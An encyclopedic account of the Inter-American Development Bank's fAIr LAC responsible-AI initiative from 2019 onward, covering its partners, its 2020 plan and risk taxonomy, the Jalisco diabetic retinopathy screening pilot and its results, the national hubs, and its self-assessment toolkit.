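# fAIr LAC: the Inter-American Development Bank's responsible AI initiative, 2019 to 2026

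## The launch of fAIr LAC in 2019: the bank, the people and the partners

fAIr LAC is an initiative of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) to promote the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Latin America and the Caribbean. The name is a small pun: the letters AI stand in capitals inside the word "fair", and LAC is the usual abbreviation for the region. The bank launched it in 2019 with public social services in mind, where AI might help to predict which pupils will drop out of school, improve a diagnosis or match people with jobs. fAIr LAC describes itself as a partnership between the public and private sectors, civil society and academic institutions. In November 2023 the IDB opened a new phase of it under the name fAIr LAC+.

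From early on, the name fAIr LAC referred to both a bank project, with a number, a budget and an approval date, and a network of companies, universities, public agencies and civil society groups. The project came first, and the bank presented the network to the public some months later.

### The bank, its social department and its laboratory

The IDB is a development bank that is owned by its member governments and lends to countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. fAIr LAC began in its Social Sector Department, which covers education, health, social protection, labor markets, gender and diversity, and migration. The department was already working on technology. In a 2024 project document, the IDB described six years of work on a digital agenda for the social sector, including a strategy for getting public platforms to exchange data, so the agenda began in about 2018, a year before fAIr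 LAC.

IDB Lab is a separate part of the IDB Group, an innovation laboratory that finances startups and experiments, partly through the Multilateral Investment Fund. It joined fAIr LAC early and worked more with entrepreneurs than with ministries.

Most of fAIr LAC's funding took the form of technical cooperation, the IDB's term for a project, usually a grant, that pays for advice, studies, training or pilots (small real-world trials) rather than large investments. For a later project, *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative*, the bank's project page lists US$150,000 from its ordinary capital, approved in April 2023. The money is "nonreimbursable", meaning it does not have to be repaid. A bank that mostly lends can use such grants to try out a subject before any government asks for a loan in it.

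### From a grant in April to a public launch

The first fAIr LAC project, RG-T3450, was a technical cooperation of this kind. Early Warning System's *Fair LAC*, an entry in a database that civil society groups use to track development bank projects, dates the vote on it to 24 April 2019 and lists its value as US$0.53 million. The project has since closed.

The project's stated purpose was narrower than the later publicity would suggest, and included no alliance or company. It was to lay the foundations for the IDB itself, "starting with the Department of the Social Sector", to develop the skills needed to support ethical and widespread use of AI in social services.

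The description of RG-T3450 had changed by the time the bank planned further pilots. Early Warning System's later entry, *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects Under fAIr LAC Initiative*, describes it as an initiative that develops tools and knowledge products for governments preparing to use AI. The bank's purchases under the project fit this later description better. One procurement notice was for the IDB's *White paper on AI Regulation in Latin America and the Caribbean*, and another was for its *Manual de IA responsable*, a manual on responsible AI for people who draw up and run public policy projects. Both documents are for readers outside the bank.

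Cristina Pombo, who led fAIr LAC, explained why a development bank took up AI ethics in *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, published in June 2020 on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). She cited a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could add US$15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. On the trend of the time, Latin America would capture only 5.4% of that, or roughly US$0.85 trillion, and so fall further behind. Pombo also worried about AI's effects within the region. It might help with problems such as diabetes, which doctors had diagnosed in 64 million people there, 35% of whom had never seen an ophthalmologist, but it might also deepen existing discrimination and serve only a few. PwC's figure is a projection and should carry little weight, but the two worries explain why the bank wanted to spread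 AI and restrain it in the same programme.

The IDB's main collaborator in designing the initiative was C Minds, a Mexican organisation. The World Economic Forum's profile *Constanza Gomez-Mont* describes C Minds as a women-led "action tank" working where new technologies, society and the environment meet, and names Gómez-Mont as its founder. She also belonged to the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

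The IDB designed fAIr LAC "in collaboration with C Minds" and with input from a group of regional experts, according to the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a survey by Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues (2020). The same sentence appears on the IDB's site for digital work in the social sector, and it is the only evidence for C Minds' part in the design. Gómez Mont is the survey's first author, but the bank repeated the credit under its own name, and there is little reason to doubt it. How the bank and C Minds divided the work is less clear. The sentence could equally describe a joint design or a bank's plan that a consultant helped to fill in.

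The IDB approved *Efficient Social Services for Vulnerable Populations in Jalisco through Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a project in the Mexican state, on 5 September 2019, according to its project page. The Multilateral Investment Fund contributed US$1.45 million, more than two and a half times the total for RG-T3450, and local counterparts were to match it. The Jalisco project's files also include an introduction to the initiative, "fAIr LAC Who We Are", dated 21 October 2019.

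The public launch came at about this time. The fullest account is from Telefónica, a Spanish telecommunications company and one of the partners. Dutra-Borges de Almeida writes in *Telefónica joins the fAIr LAC initiative to promote the ethical use* that the IDB and IDB Lab launched fAIr LAC "together with several leading global partners", and describes it as a regional technical cooperation initiative of the bank. A photograph with the article shows Luis Alberto Moreno, then the IDB's president, with representatives of the partners.

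Dutra-Borges de Almeida's article is undated and gives no location for the event. IDB Lab (BID Lab in Spanish) dates the launch to the end of 2019 in a flyer for a webinar in Uruguay, and its website describes the initiative as "born in late 2019". The exact day and city remain unclear. The initiative already had a name and a budget when Moreno posed with the partners, and Dutra-Borges de Almeida reports that the first pilot, on the early detection of an eye disease caused by diabetes, had already started in Jalisco with IDB Lab.

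### The people in charge

Marcelo Cabrol, who managed the Social Sector Department, Cristina Pombo, Natalia González Alarcón and Roberto Sánchez Ávalos signed the January 2020 technical note setting out the bank's plans. The Spanish edition, *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (Cabrol, González and colleagues), lists them alphabetically. The bank's catalogue entry for the English edition, *fAIr LAC* (Pombo, Cabrol and colleagues, 2020), lists Pombo first, ahead of her department's manager. An author list is weak evidence of who ran the work, but this one is consistent with everything else on record about Pombo's role.

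Pombo is an economist who specialised in social policy. Her profile on the OECD's AI site, *Cristina Pombo*, lists her as principal advisor and digital lead of the Social Sector Department. In that role she advised the department's manager and division heads on day-to-day operations and digital strategy, across all the department's fields from education to migration. She also led several digital projects, including fAIr LAC. Her job gave her access to every division of the department, which mattered for how the initiative worked.

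Pombo also sat in the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, which advises the organisation. In 2020 she wrote that ethical principles for AI were often vague or undefined, and that fAIr LAC had therefore adopted the OECD's AI principles instead of writing its own. She was also on the advisory board of an AI institute at Northeastern University in the United States, and Northeastern later appeared among fAIr LAC's expert advisers.

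César Buenadicha is the recurring name on the IDB Lab side. Cabrol and colleagues thank him for support and comments on the technical note, and IDB Lab's webinar flyer lists him as head of its Discovery unit and Tetsuro Narita, a senior specialist, as another speaker. According to the flyer, IDB Lab provides practical tools that help entrepreneurs build ethical principles into their products. From the start, therefore, Pombo's team worked with governments in mind, while Buenadicha's focused on young companies.

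The staff also had an advisory group. Cabrol and colleagues thank sixteen members by name but do not give their affiliations. At least two, Gómez-Mont of C Minds and Mario Arauz of the Jalisco government, came from organisations that also had a direct part in carrying out the initiative. Arauz, the government's coordinator for innovation, signed the agreement for the local project with Tec de Monterrey, a private Mexican university.

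### Who the founding partners were

Pombo's OECD profile, *Cristina Pombo*, describes fAIr LAC as "the first public-private alliance for responsible use of artificial intelligence in the region". This is best read as the IDB side's description of its own work, since it comes from the biography of the person in charge and is not based on a comparison with other bodies. Two surviving lists of partners confirm the "public-private" part, as both include companies and public bodies.

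The first list is from Telefónica's account of the launch. The second is from the *Who we are* page on fAIr LAC's website, which groups the partners into donors, experts, allies and hubs (local partnerships in one state or country). The website's list is later. It has four hubs, including one in Colombia, while Cabrol and colleagues counted three in December 2019, none of them in Colombia.

| Organisation | Launch account (Dutra-Borges de Almeida) | Initiative's website (fAIr LAC) |
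|---|---|---|
| C Minds | Main regional partner | Expert, ally, partner in the Jalisco hub |
| Google | Regional partner | Donor, expert |
| Microsoft | Regional partner | Donor, expert |
| Telefónica | Regional partner | Donor, expert |
| IDRC (Canada's International Development Research Centre) | Regional partner | Not listed |
| Tecnológico de Monterrey | Local partner | Ally, partner in the Jalisco hub |
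| AGESIC (Uruguay's digital government agency) | Local partner | Ally, partner in the Uruguay hub |
| Facebook | Local partner | Not listed |
| NTT/Everis (a technology consultancy) | Local partner | Not listed |

The word "founding" appears in neither list, so any list of founding partners has to be inferred. C Minds, Google, Microsoft and Telefónica are well supported. C Minds appears in both lists, and the bank's statement about the design also supports its inclusion. Google, Microsoft and Telefónica appear in the launch account and are the only three donors listed on the website.

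It is unclear whether IDRC, a public body that funds research in developing countries, was a regional partner, because only Telefónica's account names it as one. The technical note names IDRC and the British consultancy Oxford Insights as the organisations behind a 2019 index of how ready governments were for AI. Cabrol and colleagues relied on that index when they concluded that the region was short of policies, capacity and resources, so IDRC's work contributed to the argument for fAIr LAC, but that does not make it a partner. IDRC may have been a partner at the launch and left before the website's list was drawn up, or Telefónica may have counted an organisation with a looser tie as a partner.

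C Minds contributed labour, first on the design, then on the regional survey, then on part of the work for the Jalisco hub. The three companies' contributions are much less clear. fAIr LAC says its donors as a group contribute money, outside technical resources and links to worldwide networks, but it does not say how much any company gave or separate cash from staff time or software. The amounts on record for 2019 are the IDB's US$0.53 million and the US$2.9 million for Jalisco, half of it from the Multilateral Investment Fund and half from local counterparts. On those figures, fAIr LAC was not a creation of the technology companies, though their money may have mattered for particular activities.

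The three donors, Google, Microsoft and Telefónica, are also among the nine entries that fAIr LAC lists under "experts", the group that helps it build tools and identify good practice. These companies therefore advise on tools meant for judging the kind of technology they sell. The other experts include C Minds, Northeastern and the digital rights group Coding Rights.

Telefónica was open about its interest in fAIr LAC. It had published its own AI principles in October 2018, and Dutra-Borges de Almeida presents the initiative as a good match for them and as a platform on which to "influence the definition of ethical standards of AI in Latin America". Discussing self-regulation, Cabrol and colleagues on the bank's team warn that companies' incentives can run against the general welfare, and they want official standards and regulation to follow.

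## The plan of January 2020: aims and methods

In their technical note of January 2020, Cabrol and colleagues said fAIr LAC aimed to promote responsible AI in order to improve social services, narrow the gaps between social groups and, if all went well, ease the region's growing inequality. Their caution about inequality was sensible, because a bank can help a ministry run a better service, but how unequal a country is depends on many other things. They also recognized that AI could make inequality worse if mass-market technology became the service for the poor and personal attention became a privilege of the rich.

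The plan's diagnosis, that the region did not have enough policy, capacity or resources, came from a two-page commentary by Fabrizio Scrollini in *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019). Scrollini was director of the Latin American Open Data Initiative and also sat in fAIr LAC's advisory group. The report scored 194 countries and territories on eleven measures and placed no Latin American country in the top twenty. The diagnosis may well have been right, but it was Scrollini's own informed judgement and not a result of this scoring.

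The plan also looks much like Scrollini's advice. He suggested testing AI solutions, building a network of practitioners and developing better policies. He also regretted that the region had not combined its academic resources with public and private capital to set up AI centres. fAIr LAC's plan included pilots, a network, work on rules, and hubs.

### What the plan covered

fAIr LAC took its definition of AI from the OECD. An AI system, on this definition, is a computer system that can make predictions or recommendations, or take decisions, that influence a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives that people have set. It may work with more or less autonomy. The definition covers programs that follow hand-written rules as well as programs that learn patterns from data.

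Cabrol and colleagues concentrated on systems that produce information for decisions in social services, whether an official treated the output as advice or the system acted on it directly, and whatever kind of algorithm the system used. Their work on risk would deal mainly with machine learning, the methods that learn from data, because these had become popular and seemed to have the most to offer social services.

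The plan set aside general AI, meaning a system that can apply what it learns to many different tasks. According to the plan, every application so far was narrow, and most experts thought general AI was many years away or would never arrive. The risks it covers are therefore mostly those of a model built for one job, such as ranking patients or matching people to vacancies. General-purpose chatbots, which an agency can put to many uses without training a model itself, came later.

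The risks fall into eight groups, which the bank's team drew up from discussions with specialists and members of the advisory group.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Digital transformation and skills | Fragmented records, little or no data on poor rural areas, too few specialists |
| Understanding and policy design | AI where it is not needed, projects that start from the technology and not the social problem |
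| Infrastructure and security | Leaks of personal data, images altered to fool a model |
| Data | Past discrimination in the records, too few records for some groups |
| Development | Testing a model on the data it learned from, failing to update it |
| Use | Systematic errors against one group, unequal effects even without such errors |
| Accountability | Unclear liability, unsettled limits of privacy, results that nobody can explain |
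| Effects on society | Changes in jobs, officials who ignore or misuse a tool, monopolies of data |

Some of these are old problems of public administration. In 2016 a human error, with no AI involved, left Mexico's electoral roll, with data on about 94 million people, on a storage service without a password. Cabrol and colleagues grant that such leaks are not unique to AI. Other risks are specific to machine learning. Cabrol and colleagues cite a 2018 study of commercial face recognition by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found an error rate of 0.8% for white men and 34.7% for women with dark skin. State surveillance has no separate entry in the list, which is a gap in a plan about systems that governments run.

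### Why the OECD's principles

The OECD had issued its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 adopted them a month later. The five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness and safety; and accountability. Under the transparency principle, for example, people harmed by a system should be able to contest the result, using clear information about the factors and logic behind it.

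Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru had already adopted the OECD principles, so fAIr LAC could start from commitments these governments had made. Uruguay, where the bank was setting up a hub, had not adopted them. Pombo's complaint that AI ethics rested on vague principles only partly supports the choice of the OECD principles, since they are general too. For instance, they require that a system pose no "unreasonable" safety risk but do not define what is reasonable.

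Cabrol and colleagues found that countries had barely begun to apply the AI principles they had signed, so another list of principles would arguably have added little. fAIr LAC would instead work on the difficulties of putting principles into practice and look for solutions that suited Latin America and the Caribbean.

### The network, the pilots and the hubs

The plan had three "dimensions", each with its own lines of action. One was a diverse network centred on an advisory group of sixteen people: Carolina Aguerre, Norberto Andrade, Mario Arauz, Renata Ávila, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, Javier Barreiro, Ulises Cortés, Elkin Echeverri, Gemma Galdon Clavell, Constanza Gómez-Mont, Daniel Korn, Ana Lucía Lenis, Hugo Morales, Virginia Pardo, Fabrizio Scrollini and Joana Varón. The group was to advise on all of fAIr LAC's work, relate global debates to Latin American conditions and help guide governments'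 own AI projects.

Industry took part in the group from the start. *Promoting AI ethics research in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Andrade, 2020), a post by Facebook's global policy lead for digital and AI ethics, describes a project called GuIA.ai. Facebook, the IDB and CETyS, a research centre on technology and society, supported 19 researchers from the region, who produced eight articles and a handbook on AI ethics, regulation and policy.

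The network would also have an observatory, a public platform with a descriptive card for each use of AI in the region's social services. It would include projects with no link to the IDB, so that a ministry could look up what others had tried before starting its own. The third line of action was to find institutions working on the same things and look for ways to combine efforts. The fourth was to publicize AI's benefits and risks. Cabrol and colleagues expected the region to use AI everywhere, though not to become a leader in creating it soon, so officials, business people and citizens needed to understand those benefits and risks.

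Under the second dimension, capacity for responsible adoption, the bank would support experiments and pilots with advice, money and mentors, giving priority to those that other places could copy. Each pilot was meant to give institutions experience of running such a project and to yield lessons about uses of AI that did social good while respecting human rights. Copying a pilot would still take work, because a model that suits one city's data and needs may not suit another's. The plan also proposed incentives for officials, companies and citizens, such as recognition, access to finance and prize challenges, along with training, guides and a repository of open models.

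Cabrol and colleagues wanted each local hub to repeat the regional plan in its own state or country. A hub would build skills, prepare data, encourage demand for AI and take use cases from idea to working system. It would share its lessons with the regional team, which would also try to keep national rules from diverging enough to break up the regional market.

The three hubs of December 2019 were meant as models for their regions: Jalisco for North America, Costa Rica for Central America and Uruguay for the Southern Cone. Neither the Caribbean, which is included in the initiative's name, nor the Andean countries had a hub.

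The plan sets out what fAIr LAC would do, but it has no timetable, budget or numerical targets for the lines of action. The team left detailed descriptions of those lines to later documents.

### From guidelines to law

The third dimension, quality and risk mitigation, has a more developed theory behind it. In *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, Gasser and Almeida (2017) borrowed an idea from computer networking, where engineers divide a complicated system into layers so that they can work on each one without redoing the rest. Their model has three layers between AI applications and society. The bottom layer is technical, and holds the data and algorithms and the standards for them. The middle layer is ethical, and holds general principles, which may draw on human rights. The top layer is social and legal, and includes the institutions and laws that assign responsibility.

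The layers can develop at different speeds. Gasser and Almeida expected standards and principles in the near term and national legislation later, once applications had matured. Cabrol and colleagues kept the layers and this order, but gave companies a larger part. Self-regulation does not feature in the original description of the layers, while in the IDB's version it is a main instrument. The bank's team planned four instruments, here in order of legal force:

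- **Guidelines** would help developers and policymakers decide whether a system is necessary, how to govern its data and whether it treats groups fairly.
- **Self-regulation** would have companies check their own work with guides and checklists that set minimum levels of quality.
- **Standards** would come from independent bodies with technical committees. An outside certifier would then verify that a company or agency meets them.
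- **Binding rules** would be laws and regulations with clear consequences for those who break them. Regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities try out a technology or a rule under supervision, would help governments write them.

fAIr LAC would promote all four in parallel, but Cabrol and colleagues called self-regulation the key first step. Industry moves faster than government, they argued, and companies working with the newest technology meet its problems first. Voluntary rules are also quick to introduce, so people can try them, see how they work and change them. fAIr LAC would accordingly create an ethical self-assessment that any company could use to find its main risks and choose ways to reduce them.

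The team admitted a conflict between companies' incentives and the general welfare, which is a serious difficulty for the plan. A company that checks itself can stop when the answers start to cost it money. In a later report on AI governance, the World Bank considered industry self-governance inappropriate for especially risky uses, such as those in healthcare, one of fAIr LAC's main sectors. It also warned of "ethics-washing", or ethical talk that changes nothing. Certification would be a stronger check, but the team expected it to work partly by helping companies stand out from competitors, and a ministry that runs the only public school system has none.

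In 2020, however, Latin America had little AI law. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* dates Peru's AI law to 2023 and El Salvador's to 2025, with a bill still under discussion in Chile. Legal experts it cites fear that European-style duties could overload regulators and small companies. Self-regulation was therefore a reasonable stopgap for low-risk products, but a weak safeguard for systems that help decide who gets treatment or a benefit.

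### An illustration: flagging pupils who may drop out

In *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, Pombo put the share of Latin American students who leave before finishing high school at more than 22%. To see how the guidelines would work, suppose that an education ministry wants an algorithm to flag pupils at risk of dropping out, so that schools can offer them tutoring.

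The ministry would first consider whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate. Cabrol and colleagues would have it weigh the risk to people's rights, how many people the system affects and how vulnerable they are. The algorithm would affect children across a whole school system, many of them poor, so the ministry would need a good reason to use it. It adds little if teachers already know which pupils are about to leave. If pupils leave because they must earn money, tutoring is the wrong response, even when the algorithm identifies them accurately.

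Data governance comes next. The model might need attendance, marks and family benefit records from separate agencies, whose systems may be unable to exchange data. The ministry would have to decide who may see a pupil's score, how to secure it and how to prevent its use for other purposes, such as admissions. The model may also work well on average but badly for pupils at rural schools with poor records.

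Fairness is the hardest part, because its definitions conflict. Suppose 100 of 1,000 urban pupils and 200 of 1,000 rural pupils will drop out. Demographic parity requires the ministry to flag the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires, in this case, that future dropouts in both groups have the same chance of being flagged. If the algorithm finds 80% of future dropouts and makes no false alarms, it flags 80 urban pupils (8%) and 160 rural pupils (16%), which satisfies equality of opportunity but not parity. To restore parity without missing more rural dropouts, the ministry would have to flag another 80 urban pupils, at least 60 of whom would not have dropped out.

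A third definition, counterfactual fairness, requires that a pupil's score stay the same if only the protected attribute changes, in this case from rural to urban. But a long journey to school may be why rural pupils leave school. An algorithm that passes all these tests can still do harm if teachers give up on the pupils it flags. Cabrol and colleagues distinguish this kind of unequal impact from errors in the algorithm's output.

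They argued that what counts as fair depends on culture and context, so instead of choosing one of the definitions, fAIr LAC would work it out case by case in its pilots. That is defensible, but it left the plan without a fixed standard for judging whether a pilot was fair.

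## Hubs, pilots and tools, 2020 to mid-2023

fAIr LAC first put its plan into practice in Jalisco, in western Mexico. The agreement that Mario Arauz signed with Tec de Monterrey in November 2019 was for a project called fAIr Jalisco. González (2019), reporting for the university's news site, put the budget at US$2.9 million over three years, with US$1.45 million from the IDB, US$1 million from Tec de Monterrey and US$450,000 from the state.

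Tec de Monterrey was the "executing agency". According to The Global Health Network, this meant that the university received the bank's money, contributed cash and in-kind support of its own, and was responsible for planning and carrying out the work. The bank tracked progress and audited the accounts.

Arauz said the partners would develop predictive models for three problems: diabetic retinopathy, school dropout and juvenile delinquency. The state promised to open its data for this work. As far as the record shows, only the retinopathy work reached the public and produced results.

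### How the eye screening worked

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. It can cause permanent blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early. According to the bank's case study of the pilot, *Implementación de inteligencia artificial para mejorar la atención de la retinopatía diabética* (Tejerina, Pérez Cuevas and García Castro, 2023), Mexico's primary care clinics have no ophthalmologists, and doctors refer only 6% of the country's diabetic patients to one.

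Planning for the pilot, called RETINA-IA, began in July 2020, and the clinics saw patients from August 2021 to March 2022, so when Telefónica said at the launch that the pilot had already started, it can only have meant preparation. Salud Digital lists the three health centres as La Aurora y la Esperanza and Yugoslavia, both in Guadalajara, and Paraísos del Colli in neighbouring Zapopan.

At each centre an optometrist photographed the back of the patient's eyes. Members of the Jalisco College of Ophthalmologists examined the images and agreed on a diagnosis, and an AI program produced a provisional one from the same images. Patients with severe retinopathy, or with images too poor to grade, got a referral to the Civil Hospital of Guadalajara. The team had decided from the start that the program would not diagnose anyone by itself.

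The team used EyeArt, a foreign commercial system approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, for provisional diagnoses in the clinics, at a cost of 180 pesos (about US$9) per diagnosis. It did not use the Jalisco government's own models, which were trained on public data from other countries. The pilot therefore mostly tested a finished product in Mexican public clinics.

The team had planned for up to 12 patients a day at each clinic and expected to collect enough images in three months. The clinics' contact lists were out of date, so doctors recruited patients through WhatsApp groups, support groups and COVID-19 vaccination points. The average was five to seven patients a day.

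The ethical safeguards were also incomplete. After the state health ministry's research ethics committee approved the protocol, the team found that questions remained about how far patients' consent extended, who was legally responsible and who would look after the data. The first consent form did not cover later use of the images to improve AI models. The partners set up a four-person committee on ethical risks and governance, revised the form and restricted access to the database. Tejerina and colleagues, who wrote for the bank, deserve credit for reporting these problems.

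### What the screening found

The clinics examined 1,053 patients, two thirds of them women. The ophthalmologists found some degree of retinopathy in 168 (16%), including 54 (5% of all patients) whose retinopathy was serious enough for referral. When the partners presented the results in August 2022, Jalisco TV reported nearly 100 diagnoses, which matches neither count. The case study's figures are better to use because they include a full breakdown.

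Tejerina and colleagues incorrectly write in the case study that about 29% of participants arrived without knowing that they had a retinal condition. The share reaches 29% only if it includes about 250 people whose images nobody could grade or whom the ophthalmologists had classed as missing an eye. Some of the ungradable images may have hidden disease, but the 29% figure does not measure how many did.

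The team did report accuracy, using the ophthalmologists' diagnosis as the standard. EyeArt flagged 286 of the 306 patients who needed referral, a sensitivity of 93.5%. It correctly cleared 557 of the 747 who did not, a specificity of 74.6%. The other 190 were false alarms, so four in ten of the patients it flagged did not need referral. The 306 also include everyone with ungradable images or a missing eye, so the sensitivity mostly reflects how well EyeArt picked out those patients and is a poor measure of how well it detected retinopathy.

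EyeArt was poor at grading the disease. It correctly classified only 6% of mild cases, 19% of moderate cases, 36% of severe cases and 46% of the most advanced. Yet the Inter-American Development Bank's English summary on its website, *Implementation of artificial intelligence to improve diabetic retinopathy care*, says the algorithm classified each level well. The case study's executive summary makes the same claim, but the study's results section contradicts it.

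Salud Digital's report of the August 2022 event gives an accuracy of 96% for telling healthy patients from those with retinopathy, but doesn't name the system or the test. The figure may come from the state's own models. It cannot be EyeArt's result in the clinics, where EyeArt made the right referral decision for about 80% of patients.

Moya-Sánchez, Sánchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System for the Referral*, give clearer evidence of how well the software detects disease. Most of them work for the Jalisco government, and one, Ulises Cortés, belonged to fAIr LAC's advisory group. They used the pilot's images to compare EyeArt with RAIS-DR, a redesigned version of the state's own system. Of the 797 patients with gradable images, 54 needed referral for retinopathy. EyeArt found 53 of them and raised 181 false alarms,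 while RAIS-DR found 49 and raised 28.

RAIS-DR was more accurate overall than EyeArt (96% against 77%), and Moya-Sánchez and colleagues present the comparison as a win for their system. But RAIS-DR missed five people at risk of going blind, compared with one for EyeArt. The better choice for a health service depends on how many unnecessary appointments its few ophthalmologists can absorb. The team notes that it can adjust RAIS-DR's threshold to miss fewer cases.

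They also tested RAIS-DR for fairness and concluded that it treats groups equitably. One of the measures was equality of opportunity, which the IDB's 2020 plan had discussed. By that measure, the system found a larger share of the referable cases among patients under 60 than among older patients, a gap of about 15 percentage points. With only 54 cases in all, the gap could be due to chance, but it is also hard to conclude that the system is fair.

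### Whether patients benefited

The clinics referred 241 people to the Civil Hospital, and 129 kept their appointments. The other 112 had lost interest, moved, died or missed the appointment for another reason. This was arguably the pilot's most important finding, because screening can save a patient's sight only if treatment follows. The team later contacted patients to ask about their treatment, but Tejerina and colleagues do not report how many received it.

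The average wait for a diagnosis did fall, from 14 days at first to one or two by the end. The case study's results section attributes this to cooperation with the ophthalmologists and the team's growing experience, so the improvement was not all due to the AI. The clinics tried giving a provisional result at the same appointment only in the last weeks.

There was no control group of similar patients under ordinary care. The bank relied on a model to estimate the wider benefits. It compared systematic screening using AI in seven clinics with the usual practice of examining patients as they come in. Over ten years, the modelled benefits were 324.6 million pesos and the extra costs were 34.2 million, a return of 9.5 to 1.

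There is good reason to be cautious about that number. The estimate assumed that each clinic would screen 1,040 people in six months, but the pilot's three clinics together screened 1,053 in eight months. About 95% of the benefits are productivity gains from preventing blindness and poor sight, which depend on patients turning up for treatment. The new model also adds both systematic invitations and AI, so much of the gain might come from the invitations.

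Tec de Monterrey had described a final phase in which the partners would write a "recipe" for extending the screening to hundreds of clinics, and hoped to hand it over to the state health ministry within about nine months. At the August 2022 presentation, Enrique Cortés, the university's director of AI, still called scaling up the next step, and Tejerina and colleagues treated it as a prospect in 2023. The later use on record is in research on RAIS-DR, whose developers have put it online for specialists to try.

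Both detailed assessments of the pilot come from people involved in it, the bank's staff and the state's AI team. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, selected the state's referral system as a responsible initiative in 2020, according to IRCAI, an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices. The selection came a year before RETINA-IA examined its first patient, so it is not evidence that the screening worked.

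### The other Jalisco projects

The school dropout pilot stalled at an earlier stage. *School dropout*, fAIr LAC's page on the pilot, describes a plan to build profiles of at-risk pupils and then use AI to look for matching patterns in school data. It identifies access to the necessary information as the main obstacle, despite the state's promise to open its data.

The project produced a research article, *Del abandono a la permanencia* (Sañudo Guerra, 2022), which reviews the literature and statistics on dropout in secondary schools and presents conceptual models of how the risk factors interact. Sañudo Guerra describes this work as a first phase that deals with AI only in passing. It is groundwork for a predictive model, but there is no sign that the team built one.

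Juvenile delinquency does not appear in the later accounts. Tejerina and colleagues list school dropout, gender violence and timely medical care as the social problems that the Jalisco laboratory took up. The partners may have replaced one topic with another, but I don't know why it is missing.

fAIr Jalisco also trained officials and supported startups. At a forum in 2023 the partners presented three years of results, which Tec de Monterrey's *Apoyo a startups, clave para la inteligencia artificial* puts at more than 300 officials trained and 24 companies through an acceleration programme called PASIA. These are counts of participants. They do not show what the officials did with the training or how the companies fared.

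### Uruguay, Colombia and Costa Rica

In Uruguay, the digital government agency AGESIC hosted the hub, which was meant to help carry out the country's AI strategy for digital government. fAIr LAC's *Uruguay* lists five courses for different groups of officials, including managers, lawyers and technicians. By August 2021, more than 70 people had joined a community of practice.

Uruguay was further ahead than Jalisco on school dropout. The public education authority, ANEP, had a model to predict which lower secondary pupils would disengage, and the hub listed it as being in its final stage. An assistant for finding educational content was just starting, and projects in health and social development were still exploratory. The list gives no results for any of these projects.

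The Presidency of the Republic backed the hub in Colombia, which worked mostly on policy. According to fAIr LAC's *Colombia*, the hub supported the government's ethical framework for AI, a dashboard to monitor whether public bodies apply it, and a mission of experts on talent, employment and sustainability. *Colombia* names only one project, a system at the Department of Social Prosperity that looks for anomalies in the documents of people who receive cash transfers. A false alarm could delay a poor family's payment, so it made sense to ask for safeguards there.

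Costa Rica's hub has two plausible starting dates. Cabrol and colleagues counted it among three hubs in December 2019, but CINDE's *Costa Rica will promote the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2021) announces its launch on 29 September 2021 as the fourth hub, after Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay. Probably the bank had chosen Costa Rica by the end of 2019 and the hub opened 21 months later, after Colombia's. The 2021 date marks the start of public activity.

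CINDE, Costa Rica's investment promotion agency, convened the hub. Its advisory council met monthly and brought together ministries, the social security fund, universities and companies including Intel and Microsoft. CINDE counted itself as representing civil society, which is questionable because its work is attracting foreign companies. The main product featured in fAIr LAC's *Costa Rica* is a paper on why the country needed a policy framework for responsible AI.

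### fAIr LAC in a box

While the hubs worked locally, the regional team wrote guides that anyone could use. "fAIr LAC in a box" (fAIr LAC, 2022) contains five of these guides, with videos and worksheets.

| Tool | Intended users | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical self-assessment for the public sector | Public agencies | A questionnaire to find warning signs of ethical risk |
| Project formulation handbook | Project directors | What to consider from a model's design to its monitoring |
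| Data science handbook | Technical teams | Good practice for avoiding results that defeat the project's aims |
| Ethical self-assessment for the entrepreneurial ecosystem | Startups, funders and accelerators | The main ethical points in developing a product, and ways to reduce risks |
| Algorithmic audit guide | Organisations considering an audit | Whether a system needs an audit, and what the audit should examine |

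The box covers two of the four instruments in the 2020 plan, guidelines and self-regulation. It contains no certified standard. The audit guide comes closest to an outside check. Its supporting material includes the final report on an audit of a system called Laura, so at least one audit took place.

The entrepreneurs' guide appeared in May 2021 as the Inter-American Development Bank's *Ethical Assessment of AI for Actors within the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem*. IDB Lab developed it, and dates the start of work on its self-assessment tool for entrepreneurs, fAIr LAC 3S, to 2020. To see how the guide works, suppose that a young company is writing software to rank job applicants. It would first find its level of development among the three that the guide covers, which run from a bare idea to an established small or medium-sized business. Then it would go through the guiding questions for that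 level in six areas:

1. **Conceptualization and design.** The company might consider whether ranking people is a good answer to the employer's problem, and who could lose by it.
2. **Governance and security.** It would settle who is responsible for the applicants' data and who may see it.
3. **Human involvement.** A recruiter may need the power to overrule the ranking, and enough time to use it.
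4. **The AI life cycle.** Past hiring records may favour men, and a model that learns from them may do so too.
5. **Relevant actors.** Employers pay for the software, but applicants bear the consequences.
6. **Communications.** The company would decide what to tell applicants about how the ranking works.

The last step is to turn the weak answers into a list of improvements. The guide gives project funders and accelerators some of the responsibility, so that the work does not depend on the founder alone. This is its best idea, because an investor can withhold money until the answers improve. But applicants still have to rely on the investor taking an interest.

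Hermosilla's manual for public projects, *Responsible use of AI for public policy*, is for officials who formulate, lead and monitor projects that use AI to support decisions. It starts with the policy problem, since AI is useful only if it fits that problem and someone has dealt with the ethical and legal questions. The toolbox also includes a template for a feasibility workshop and a design worksheet, so that a ministry can find out whether an idea is workable before paying for a system.

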